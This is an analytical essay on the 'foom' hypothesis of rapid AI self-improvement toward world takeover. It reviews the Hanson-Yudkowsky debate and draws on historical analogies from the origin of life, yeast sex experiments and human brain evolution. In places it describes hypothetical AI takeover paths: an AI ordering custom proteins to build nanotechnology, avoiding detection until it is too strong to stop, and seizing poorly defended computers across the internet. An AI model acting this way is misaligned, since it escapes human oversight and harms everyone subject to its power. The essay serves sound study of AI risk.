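# The AI foom scenario: could one basic change in design take a cheap, weak AI to world dominance?

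## What the foom scenario claims

The foom scenario is the hypothesis that one artificial intelligence (AI) system, once it can redesign the way it thinks, could go within weeks or less from a cheap program that a single person outperforms to a power that the rest of the world combined cannot resist. Nobody has observed such an event, so supporters and critics argue largely from history, especially from the few times when the process that produces new designs itself changed.

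The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers date it to 1965). He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how such an explosion would go in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a live debate from 2011. Their exchange popularized the word "foom", which is not an acronym. An editor of the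 LessWrong wiki page of the same name as the book explained it as shorthand for an intelligence explosion with a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt one.

### A rise that is both fast and local

Yudkowsky defined foom as a "fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that the increase happens inside one AI while everyone else stays roughly where they were. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He suggested that the AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver within seventy-two hours.

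Yudkowsky observed that most critics object to the claim that the takeoff would be fast, whereas Hanson objects to the claim that it would be local, with a single system pulling ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson himself expects large changes in the speed of growth, and thought history gave reason to watch for a transition, some time in the next century, to world growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites Hanson's 1998 model of an economy that runs on software copies of human brains, where world output doubles on a scale of months. He stresses that a general speedup of this kind is a different thesis from the intelligence explosion. Even very rapid growth is not a foom if it enriches every firm and country and no single system pulls ahead.

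Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. A two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week, about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow. Hanson replied that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Speed therefore matters mainly because it rules out a period when the AI is visible but still weak enough to stop.

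In 2014, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson restated the scenario in a way that shows what he finds hard to accept. A single project, using a tiny fraction of the world's resources, builds a single machine. At first the machine is so weak that one person with the usual tools, including any software on the market, can beat it most of the time. Within weeks, say, it is so powerful that it easily takes over the world. The project therefore starts behind the market and must then improve its software faster than all the other firms, laboratories and programmers combined, who are already trying as hard as they can. Hanson asked what could possibly give one small project such an advantage.

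Yudkowsky allowed for a somewhat higher starting point. In the path he considered the main danger, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but works much faster. It starts to improve itself, reaches the level of a very smart human, grasps how intelligence works, and only then improves extremely fast. In another path, which he thought less likely but could not exclude, researchers have to bring the AI to average human ability before it can do anything for itself. He allowed "some number of years" of development before the critical point. The version of the scenario that starts with a cheap, weak AI is therefore the most demanding one. A near-human system built over years of expensive work would need to improve much less, though Hanson's question about the rest of the world would still apply.

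### Hanson's three steps, and Yudkowsky's correction

Hanson wrote the best-known short version of the argument himself. He thought it was up to Yudkowsky to supply one, and when none came he reconstructed it, in a post that he called "AI Go Foom":

1. A machine can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware. People could in principle alter their own brains, but they understand them so poorly that in practice they change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts. All else equal, the machine is better placed to improve itself.
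2. A mind without arbitrary limits on its capacity, if it concentrates on improving itself, can probably do so indefinitely. It grows slowly while it is dull and faster as it gets smarter, and the rate also depends on how many of its own parts it can usefully change. All else equal, then, a machine's intelligence must grow faster than a human brain's.
3. Whatever its initial handicap, the system that grows faster eventually wins. If its advantage in growth rate is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world.

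In Hanson's version, a self-improving machine speeds up smoothly from whatever level it starts at. Yudkowsky replied that he expected a threshold, below which the machine's progress is flat and above which it fooms. He used the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at constant speed, a graph of the barrow's position is a straight line. If the speed depends on how far the barrow has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. An AI that uses its ideas to improve its own thinking creates the same kind of feedback, and Yudkowsky thought that human progress had never included feedback so direct.

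The connection can also be too weak to matter. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can use it on its own code. The compiler might then run 50 per cent faster, but using it on itself again brings no further gain, because the faster version applies the same optimisations as the slower one. Yudkowsky later modelled the feedback with equations and concluded that steady progress at a pace humans could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He called this a narrow "keyhole" between progress that stalls and progress that explodes.

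This correction makes the hypothesis harder to test. If Hanson's reconstruction were right, one could measure how quickly today's self-improving programs gain and extrapolate. But if there is a threshold, then even shortly before a foom one would see a long run of programs that improve themselves a little and then stop, and one would see the same if foom were impossible. This is a large part of why the debate turned to older and stranger examples.

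### The arithmetic of catching up

The claim that the faster grower eventually wins is arithmetically sound. Twenty doublings multiply capability by 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, so a system that starts with one millionth of the capability of the rest of the world would end nearly 5 per cent above the world's starting level. At one doubling a week, this takes 20 weeks. In that time, an economy that doubles every fifteen years (Hanson's figure) grows by less than 2 per cent, so the system would still be ahead.

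The time the system needs to catch up depends heavily on its doubling time and very little on the size of the initial gap. A system that starts a thousand times further back, at one billionth of the world's capability, needs ten more doublings, which take ten more weeks. But at one doubling a year, the original 20 weeks become more than 20 years.

Hanson thought the real distance was far greater than a factor of a million. He measured capability as something like economic output. There are roughly ten orders of magnitude between one person and the world's population, and the AI presumably starts out far less capable than one person, so he guessed that a foom would have to span over twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. He took Yudkowsky to be proposing that this would happen in a week or so, which would require capability to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky said this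 did not sound right. He pictured years of work up to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude (roughly seven to twenty doublings) to reach nanotechnology, and more after that. The worked example of a millionth is therefore at the top of Yudkowsky's range for the stretch from the critical point to nanotechnology, and well below Hanson's total. Even an AI that matched the world's capability would not necessarily rule it.

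Two premises do most of the work in this calculation, and the slogan about the faster grower hides both of them.

One assumption is that the growth rate holds. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the twenty doublings take 57 weeks. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take about 127 years, by which time the rest of the world is growing faster than the system is. If each takes 10 per cent less time, they take less than nine weeks, so assuming a constant rate could also overestimate the time needed. Hanson's case against foom relies heavily on this sensitivity. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can pick two factors that reinforce each other, leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, and get a curve that goes to infinity.

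The world economy provides a good objection to Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, in which steady exponential growth is the improbable outcome. The economy is full of feedback loops, yet it has grown at a steady exponential rate for a long time. Yudkowsky answers that those loops never closed completely. Farmers, scientists and computer makers all reinvested their gains, but none of them could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental machinery.

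The other premise is that the gains stay local. If every improvement leaks to rivals within a week, the rivals double too, and the system remains a million times smaller than the rest of the world however fast it grows. A project can try to prevent this by keeping its improvements to itself, but Hanson pointed out that it then has nothing to sell and loses revenue that would have helped it grow.

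Hanson illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret, using each to improve the others over many rounds, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The nearest real example that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could show a thousand professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders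 and users.

Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, so his example is a weak test of claims that a team would. But in discussing it, Yudkowsky explained how he thinks AI differs. He mainly emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to the competitor or changes its structure. A better computer mouse helps the person who uses it but doesn't change their brain.

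### Object level, meta level and protected level

Yudkowsky built this difference into a general account of where good designs come from. He used "optimisation process" to mean anything that searches a very large space of possible designs or plans and hits small targets in it. If a car's parts were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all. A working car is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, but quite likely when engineers are involved. Natural selection and human thought both count as optimisation processes, although neither pursues a consistent goal and Yudkowsky offered the description as an approximation.

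The products of such a process make up the object level, and the process that makes them is the meta level. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is a cat. The animal, with its eyes, liver and reflexes, belongs to the object level. The meta level is the cycle that produced it, in which genes mutate and recombine, and animals reproduce or fail to. The cat is far more complicated than the cycle. He saw nothing odd in this, because selection began by accident, whereas the cat is the product of millions of years of selection. A cat's brain also searches for solutions in a small way during the animal's life, but what the cat learns is lost when it dies, so cat brains have added very little to the world's stock of designs.

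Evolution builds on itself because one adaptation opens the way to others. But through nearly all of evolution, animals do not alter the background cycle of mutation and selection. Yudkowsky called such a background process a protected level. In human culture, the protected level is the brain. Each scientific discovery leads to more, but scientists' brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, did not gain a mind that follows it by doing so. Yudkowsky compared this to someone leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, so progress can accelerate even though the jumper's legs stay the same.

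An AI could in principle improve its own ability to solve problems. A sufficiently sophisticated program that writes a chess player is working on something other than itself. But if it finds a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and itself relies on the old method, it could install the new one in its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, the improvements a system makes to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Some things would stay fixed, such as the machine code at first and the laws of physics always, but none of them searches for improvements.

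Yudkowsky did not expect every intrusion on a protected level to have spectacular results. He could well believe, for example, that the economy would double in about seven years if a series of drugs came on the market that each raised IQ by five points. The drugs would make thinking a little better without changing its basic structure, and in such cases he was content to extrapolate from past trends.

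An AI with no protected level would not necessarily be able to improve itself. A weak AI with full access to its own code would do nothing useful with it, and Yudkowsky compared this to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. Hanson went further, arguing that the ability to change one's own meta level need not bring the wisdom to change it well, so the invention that first provides that ability might be minor. Both accept that access is not enough, but they disagree about how soon competence would follow, and no definition of levels can settle that.

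### What makes a change basic

Hanson read this scheme as a ranking, in which deeper changes speed things up more, and called the result "meta-level determinism". He sorted innovations into three tiers. The top tier holds the dominant optimisation process itself, which was first natural selection, then human brains with culture, and then perhaps a fully general AI. The middle tier holds improvements to such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science. The bottom tier holds the key object-level inventions that make other inventions possible.

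This reading predicts that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, much smaller ones with the middle tier, and still smaller ones with everything else. Hanson compared these predictions with the record and found little support for them. The speedups that came with humans, farming and industry looked to him about equal in size, and he doubted that either writing or scientific thinking had caused the farming and industry speedups.

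Yudkowsky said he did not hold the ranking. He wrote that some object-level innovations are huge, and that he would expect a record full of big events with nothing "meta" about them, because changes to the optimiser are so rare. In his view, progress can even accelerate exponentially without such a change, if knowledge keeps opening up new opportunities to gain knowledge. He had never tried to derive the predictions that Hanson tested, and he distrusted the measure of progress used to test them. For example, a new kind of wolf might burn 10 per cent more energy and hunt 20 per cent better. It would displace the old kind, and the land would then support fewer wolves. Measuring progress by counting wolves would show a decline, even though selection had produced a better hunter.

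It is also unclear which changes count as basic. Yudkowsky thought it partly a matter of taste whether the first cells count as a change to the meta level, and he conceded that his abstractions were already breaking down when he came to DNA. If one can decide whether a change was basic after seeing how much it did, the claim that basic changes have large effects is almost empty. Hanson asked why we should expect a future change at the meta level to cause a speedup if past speedups have no particular relation to past changes at that level.

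Yudkowsky answered that his thesis concerns something without precedent. He said that history shows what optimisation achieves without recursion, and invited readers to imagine what would happen if it were added. Hanson granted that innovations at the meta level may well be bigger on average than others. Their remaining disagreement is narrower than it first looks. The past can show how much happened when a small part of an optimiser changed. Extending that to an optimiser that can change all of itself takes a further argument, which historical evidence can only make more or less plausible.

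In place of tiers Yudkowsky proposed three quantities that together determine how fast an optimisation process moves:

- Slope is the number and quality of the improvements within reach of the present position, or how low the fruit hangs.
- Resources are what the process has to search with. For evolution this means the number of individuals in a population, and for a program it means computing power, data and trials.
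- Efficiency is the amount of search that a given stock of resources yields, and it depends on how the optimiser is built.

In these terms, a basic change, in the strict sense, raises efficiency by altering the structure of the optimiser. An ordinary invention mostly increases resources or slope. Yudkowsky thought farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people on a worse diet. It greatly increased the number of brains but left each brain much the same, so it was a gain in resources. An invention may also expose a rich new region of possibilities, which is a gain in slope, and that gain can be enormous even though the optimiser hasn't changed.

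A gain in only one of the three quantities may achieve less than expected. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it plans to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He guessed that for a system midway between brute-force search and human insight, ten thousand times the computing power might bring only ten times the speed. The fifty years would then shrink to five, which is a remarkable gain but far from a foom. To get from five years to weeks, the AI would have to use the extra speed to make itself more efficient, and then use that efficiency to make itself more efficient again. Evolution and human culture could each improve one or two of the quantities while the rest barely changed, but in the foom scenario all three rise together in one system.

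Neither man claimed that this scheme yields precise forecasts. Yudkowsky admitted that it has many adjustable parts and said he tried to use it only for questions that looked easy. One was whether the curves fall within the narrow range that would allow a gentle takeoff. Hanson did not think that question was easy, and he wanted the scheme connected to data before anyone placed much confidence in it.

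A historical case can supply some of that data if we can answer four questions about it. What changed, and was the change basic enough to alter the optimiser itself, or did it only give the optimiser more to work with? How much ability or speed did it add? How long did the gain take to arrive, including the slow preparation before the sudden part? Did the gain stay with one party, or did it spread to everyone else?

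## Natural selection, cells and sex

Before life began, nothing in the universe searched for better designs, so the arrival of natural selection is the most basic change in history. Yudkowsky (2008) started his account of the past with it in *The First World Takeover*. In his account, not much happened for the first nine billion years after the Big Bang. Some stars burned longer than others, but a long-lived star did not pass on whatever made it last, so the next star to form was no more likely to last. How common a kind of thing was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it then survived.

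Chance alone produces very little complexity. Yudkowsky measured improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of random arrangements that would work. A 40-bit pattern turns up about once in a trillion tries. A 1,000-bit pattern turns up about once in 10<sup>301</sup> tries, so we would not expect one to arise by chance anywhere in the universe.

The first replicator was a pattern that caused copies of itself to form. It may have been a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) a few dozen units long, or a ring of chemicals in which each helped the next to form. Yudkowsky supposed for illustration that such a pattern had a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of arising, and that it then made ten billion copies of itself. Anyone sampling tidal pools at random would then be ten billion times more likely to find it. He thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies.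 Some faulty copies replicated better than the original, so they became common, and errors in copying them produced new designs close to the improved one. Selection could therefore reach a 1,000-bit pattern through a long series of steps, none of them hopelessly improbable.

Cumulative search, in which a good design produces slightly different copies of itself, began with the replicator. One reader objected that lifeless processes optimise too, since lightning takes a short path and water flows down to the sea. But a bolt of lightning does not build on the one before it, and although a river deepens its own bed, a good river course does not produce varied copies of itself in other valleys.

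The amount of living matter had little to do with how advanced life was. Any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the replicators. Yudkowsky imagined replacing a few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern algae and bacteria. There would have been less life, but it would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and its numbers would recover within a handful of doublings. Going from one copy to ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or roughly a month at one doubling a day, whereas getting from the first replicator to a modern bacterium took billions of years. A foom requires rapid progress in ability, not just in the number of copies.

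### In what sense life took over

Extrapolation would not have revealed any of this in advance. An observer who knew only stars and rocks might have noticed a molecule copying itself and still have expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have guessed better. Foreseeing squirrels would have required a detailed model of how the new kind of search works. Another reader pointed out that people thinking about AI today are not in that observer's position, because Hanson already expected an abrupt transition through software copies of human brains. Past trends don't predict imaginary breaks in history either, so the failure of extrapolation in one case doesn't help us tell which predicted breaks are real.

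Yudkowsky used "took over" to mean that the future of the universe, including distant stars, will probably depend on what life does, and therefore on one small group of atoms in a pool rather than on the molecules around it. So far, life has altered the surface of only one planet, and Earth's crust still vastly outweighs it. Hanson agreed with the history, except that he thought life more likely than not began before Earth did. Few if any copies of the original replicator survive, and Yudkowsky himself said that evolution was what took over. The replicator's descendants have competed with and eaten one another ever since, so control is much less concentrated than it would be under a single AI that stayed in charge.

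The replicator also had no rivals. Nothing else was searching for improvements, so, as Yudkowsky noted, questions about sharing or trading them did not arise. Hanson's explanation in *Emulations Go Foom*, a post of 22 November 2008, is compatible with this. He attributed life's vast lead over nonlife mainly to how enormously hard it was for innovations to leak from one to the other. A mountain, for example, cannot copy a gene, whereas a new AI would appear among people, companies and programs that already look for improvements and can often copy one another's. The origin of life is therefore strong evidence that a new kind of optimiser can come to matter more than everything before it, but very weak evidence about how one would fare against established optimisers or whether it could win in weeks.

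### Which later events changed selection itself

Once natural selection began, the way it worked rarely changed. *Life's Story Continues* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sorts the main later events by whether they altered the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection or only made new designs possible within that cycle.

Cells are hard to classify. A chemical that does something useful in open water helps its neighbours as much as itself. Inside a membrane, the benefit stays with the molecules that produced it, and they all reproduce or fail together. This made specialisation worthwhile and opened an enormous range of new designs, so Yudkowsky counted cells mostly as a gain in slope. He left it as a matter of taste whether they also changed the process, since they leave the basic cycle more or less as it was, but thought that anyone who counts sex as such a change should count cells too. A reader suggested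 that membranes first helped just by keeping chemicals close together, so that they reacted faster. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably the immediate advantage, and said that the larger effect on evolution followed by accident. Cells could therefore have spread as an ordinary invention and still have changed the process.

DNA has a better claim to have improved the process of selection. An RNA replicator has to do chemical work and also serve as the template for its own copies, and a shape that suits one task may not suit the other. DNA separates the two tasks. It also copies more accurately, so a lineage can keep more information in total before errors erode it. Yudkowsky treated this higher limit as a direct improvement to selection.

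He said "Meh, so what" to the next candidates, chains of bacteria-like cells and the first complex cells (eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and yeast). This dismissal was probably too hasty. One reader cited Lane and Martin, who argued in 2010 that mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, let those cells support much larger genomes. If DNA counts as a change of process because it lets a lineage store more information, it seems mitochondria should count too.

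Sex is Yudkowsky's clearest example of a change to how evolution works. It adds a step to the cycle, in which two parents' genes recombine before selection acts on the result. Many-celled animals, whose genetically identical cells specialise in a controlled way, made a huge range of new designs possible, but evolution worked on them as it had before. Yudkowsky saw hardly any change in the process between the first sexual animals and the first humans, although brains grew more sophisticated throughout.

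### Hanson's fossil test

Hanson had tried to check the importance of such changes five months earlier. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008), he compared five dramatic events from the traditional fossil record with the three tiers he read into Yudkowsky's view, in which the upper tiers should produce the most dramatic events.

| Event in the fossil record | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's later verdict |
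|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mostly new designs; change of process a matter of taste |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (chains of simple cells) | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes (Hanson marked this one as uncertain) | 1.1 | Change of process |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | New designs only |

Hanson found that none of the five belonged to the first tier, the arrival of a new optimiser, and that perhaps two belonged to the second, improvements to an existing optimiser. Because the early record is too poor to expect a close match, he concluded only that the data did not strongly support the ranking.

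The test is even weaker than that caution suggests. The list starts with cells, but on Yudkowsky's account selection was at work before cells existed. A self-copying molecule in a pool leaves no fossil, so the most important first-tier event could not have appeared on the list. The gaps between the dates are also hard to interpret, as Hanson (1998) had himself pointed out, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers to ask about the timing. The four billion years it took on Earth are therefore compatible with any expected time longer than a few billion years, including one so long that intelligence never evolves on most similar planets.

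Yudkowsky's reply, *Observing Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), questioned the measure. His example of better wolves that leave fewer wolves rules out population counts, and he drew on the biologist George Williams for the rest of his argument. In 1966 Williams had asked what it could mean to call one animal more advanced than another. The "simple" liver fluke swims, burrows into a snail, multiplies there in two further forms, burrows out again, waits on a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep, which is a more complicated life than a frog's. The number of species is also a poor measure, because sex might increase it by speeding up adaptation or reduce it by holding a population together through interbreeding.

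Yudkowsky would measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He also expected sex to raise the limit on how much complexity a lineage can maintain. He said that he would be surprised if sex had no effect on the speed of evolution, but that deriving a prediction about fossils from this was difficult and controversial. This is a fair answer to Hanson's test, but if fossils cannot show whether a change in the evolutionary process sped up adaptation, Yudkowsky cannot use them as evidence that it did.

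### Sex in the laboratory

Yeast can reproduce with or without sex and goes through about ten generations a day, so biologists can measure the speed of adaptation directly. McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, grew six populations that had sex every 90 generations and twelve that never did. Each descended from a single clone and had an effective size of about 100,000 cells. To make sure the sexual populations mated, the team used drugs and missing nutrients to kill cells that had skipped a step, and fewer than 0.1 per cent survived. After about 1,000 generations and 11 rounds of sex, they measured how much each population had improved by growing it in competition with a marked ancestral strain.

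The sexual populations had adapted faster, by a margin that chance would produce in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The improvement was modest, and the team's chart of fitness gains for both groups goes up only to 20 per cent.

Sequencing four populations of each kind showed where the advantage came from. The team detected 183 new mutations in the asexual lines and 167 in the sexual ones. In the asexual lines, 143 mutations (78 per cent) spread through most of the population, and silent mutations, which leave proteins unchanged, spread about as often as those that alter proteins. In the sexual lines, only 27 (16 per cent) spread that widely. Of these, 22 altered a protein and none was silent.

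Without sex, all the mutations in a cell spread or die out together. If two useful mutations arise in different cells, their descendants compete, and one of the two is usually lost. Harmful mutations can also spread alongside a useful one, and the team found that some did. With sex, useful mutations from different lineages can end up in one cell without the harmful ones. The team found no harmful mutation that had spread through a sexual population.

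They also ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. The conditions of the sexual cycle did not raise the mutation rate, and asexual populations that were periodically mixed in pairs adapted no faster than unmixed ones. The result is therefore a clear example of a gain in efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense. *Embracing Complexity* (2023), a review of yeast experiments that start from genetically varied populations, also concludes that sexual reproduction makes adaptation more efficient.

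In theory, the effect can be much larger. A reader of *Observing Optimization* quoted results from MacKay's textbook on information theory, which analyses an idealised genome made of bits. Without recombination, selection gains about half a bit of fitness per generation. With recombination, it gains about the square root of the genome's size, which for a million bits is 1,000 bits per generation, or 2,000 times as much. The effect in the yeast was far smaller. They mated only once in 90 generations, and they started as clones, so they had little variety to recombine. Sex helps selection sort mutations but does not supply more of them, so an optimiser with a better structure can still have too little variation to select from.

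The mechanism is also a mixed precedent for a local takeover. In the asexual yeast, a single lineage repeatedly took over the population, carrying all its mutations with it, and these populations adapted more slowly than the sexual ones. Sex helped by letting innovations pass from one lineage to another, whereas cells had helped by keeping the benefits of an innovation with the molecules that produced it.

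Yudkowsky argued that evolution so rarely improves its own process because selection cannot favour a change for a benefit that arrives a thousand generations later. The change has to help its carriers within a generation or two, or it dies out, so in his view the fact that sex speeds up evolution does not explain why sex evolved. Some readers replied that faster adaptation might help at once, for instance by keeping offspring ahead of parasites, and Yudkowsky found the parasite hypothesis plausible. Sexual reproduction can also be hard to maintain. In *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes* (2022), the researchers selected laboratory yeast stringently for sexual reproduction, but what seem to have been asexual "cheaters" still came to dominate about half of the populations, more often where selection was more intense.

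Unlike natural selection, an engineer can adopt a change whose benefits will come much later and protect it until then. The rarity of such changes in biology is therefore poor evidence that they are hard to find or have little effect. But this does not show that an AI would find many of them, or that each would make the next one easier.

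## The human brain

Woods and Hare, in *Out of Our Minds*, place the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees about six million years ago. That is less than a six-hundredth of the time since the first cells appeared. Both lineages kept evolving by the same cycle of mutation, sex and selection, but only ours built a technological civilisation. If so little extra evolution made so much difference, a modest improvement to an AI might do the same. This comparison has become the most common historical argument for a fast takeoff.

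In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of early humans but have never encountered intelligence. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex things about a thousand times faster than evolution does. The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a handaxe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. The Believer finally risks sounding ridiculous, but still greatly underestimates brains by predicting that in a billion years they may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

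Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he mainly wanted readers to feel how absurd human intelligence would have sounded in advance. One reader objected that this makes radical change look possible without making it any more probable. The example of the first replicator has the same limit, but we have more evidence about the human brain, because chimpanzees are still alive and the species in between left fossils.

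### Falling up the stairs

The Skeptic's hardest question in *Surprised by Brains* is why chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of their genetic material with humans, aren't 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The Believer offers several guesses but admits that the question is hard to untangle. For example, learning in childhood might build on itself like compound interest, or a single missing part might make the difference between walking and flying.

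In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that the human brain developed through a cascade, in which each improvement made the next more likely. Apes already model what other apes are up to. In the human line, this might have led to better models of oneself, then to recursion (thoughts nested inside other thoughts), then to language and politics. Politics would have rewarded outwitting rivals, and eventually people might have come to prefer witty mates. Yudkowsky did not vouch for this order, which is hard to read from fossils. He claimed only that a whole series of improvements put humans ahead, and that the series never started in chimpanzees.

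A cascade can produce what looks like a sudden jump even if the search behind it never speeds up. The idea is useful for the foom scenario because it doesn't require a new force to appear just before the takeoff. It is much less useful for forecasting, since we could tell a similar story about chimpanzees if they had built the cities. Yudkowsky conceded that he had a sample of one, produced by a process very unlike human thought, and that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

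### From growing brains to better designs

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to draw a firmer conclusion from the same history. If each gain in intelligence took ten times as much search as the one before, a self-improving AI would soon stall. He argued that human ancestry shows no such pattern, and that this is evidence about the returns on effort spent improving a mind.

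By the dates Yudkowsky used, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. An obvious objection is that these are just three named fossils, and that the first stretch may have contained far more improvement than the second. Yudkowsky answered, admitting that his argument was somewhat loose, that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats suited to speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or somewhat rising rate.

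A second clue is that the brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Selection tends to shift energy towards whichever organ does most for survival and reproduction. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth very little, the saved energy would go to the immune system or some other organ, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky inferred that better designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Both better thinking and larger brains must therefore have continued to aid survival and reproduction for a long time.

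Another possible explanation for the steady progress is that improvements became much harder to find while selection on brains became much stronger, so that the two effects cancelled out. Yudkowsky thought that selection on brains had almost certainly intensified, because hominids increasingly competed by their wits. But he used a standard result from population genetics to argue that this could not hide a steep fall in the value of each improvement. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size.

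In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If successive mutations had brought smaller and smaller benefits, brain evolution would have become extremely slow.

The weak point is that these benefits are measured in surviving offspring, and the number of offspring need not rise with problem-solving ability. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, someone very slightly cleverer than their rivals can have many more children while being almost no better at practical tasks. Yudkowsky accepted that this kind of sexual selection would weaken his inference. Highly able people can also have few children. John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses as his standard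 example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

Yudkowsky expected each improvement to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can hold the whole design in mind. Evolution cannot plan, so it rarely reaches a design whose half-finished versions are useless. Freely rotating wheels, for instance, have evolved only a handful of times. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach a human one. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural machinery, and he called human intelligence the icing on a chimpanzee cake. He allowed that the last step to human intelligence might be unusually hard for engineers, but saw no evidence for it.

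Finally, he considered a mind that improves itself instead of being shaped by the steady, blind pressure of natural selection, and again concluded that there is a threshold between stalling and foom.

The early steps of this argument are stronger than the later ones. Human evolution counts against the view that every gain in intelligence demands exponentially more hardware, since brains grew about fourfold rather than a hundredfold. But the record ends at the human level, and its most recent part supports the argument less. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and many people with above-average heads were born without their mothers dying in childbirth. Yudkowsky concluded that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. The reason may be that better thinking no longer led to more children, or that adding brain tissue no longer improved thinking.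 The second would be a much bigger problem for an AI trying to become more capable by adding hardware, but we can't tell from the fossils which explanation is right.

The evolution of human intelligence is even weaker evidence about how fast an AI would improve. It took millions of years, without recursive self-improvement. That gives us no reason to expect an AI that can improve itself to take only weeks, unless we separately estimate how strong the feedback would be.

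### How basic was the change?

The gross anatomy suggests a fairly minor change. Yudkowsky himself described the human brain as looking like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments. He explained the lack of new structures by how slowly evolution builds complex organs. A mutation that helps only in the presence of another cannot spread until the other is common, so the few hundred thousand generations separating us from chimpanzees were too few to build a complex new organ.

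He did not think size explained the difference, though. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement of an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have got there much sooner. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, the methods a brain uses to learn and solve problems. Such a change could be important without showing in the brain's overall shape.

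Hanson instead attributes the difference to humans' ability to build up innovations from one generation to the next. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that a human who grew up without accumulated culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee. The basic way to learn from others is to sit beside someone, watch what they do and try to copy it. This takes good observation, an ability to map another person's movements onto one's own body, and fine muscle control. Speech also requires precise control of the mouth. Each of these abilities seemed to Hanson to be a modest improvement on something chimpanzees can already do, but he thought that together they carried humans over a threshold.

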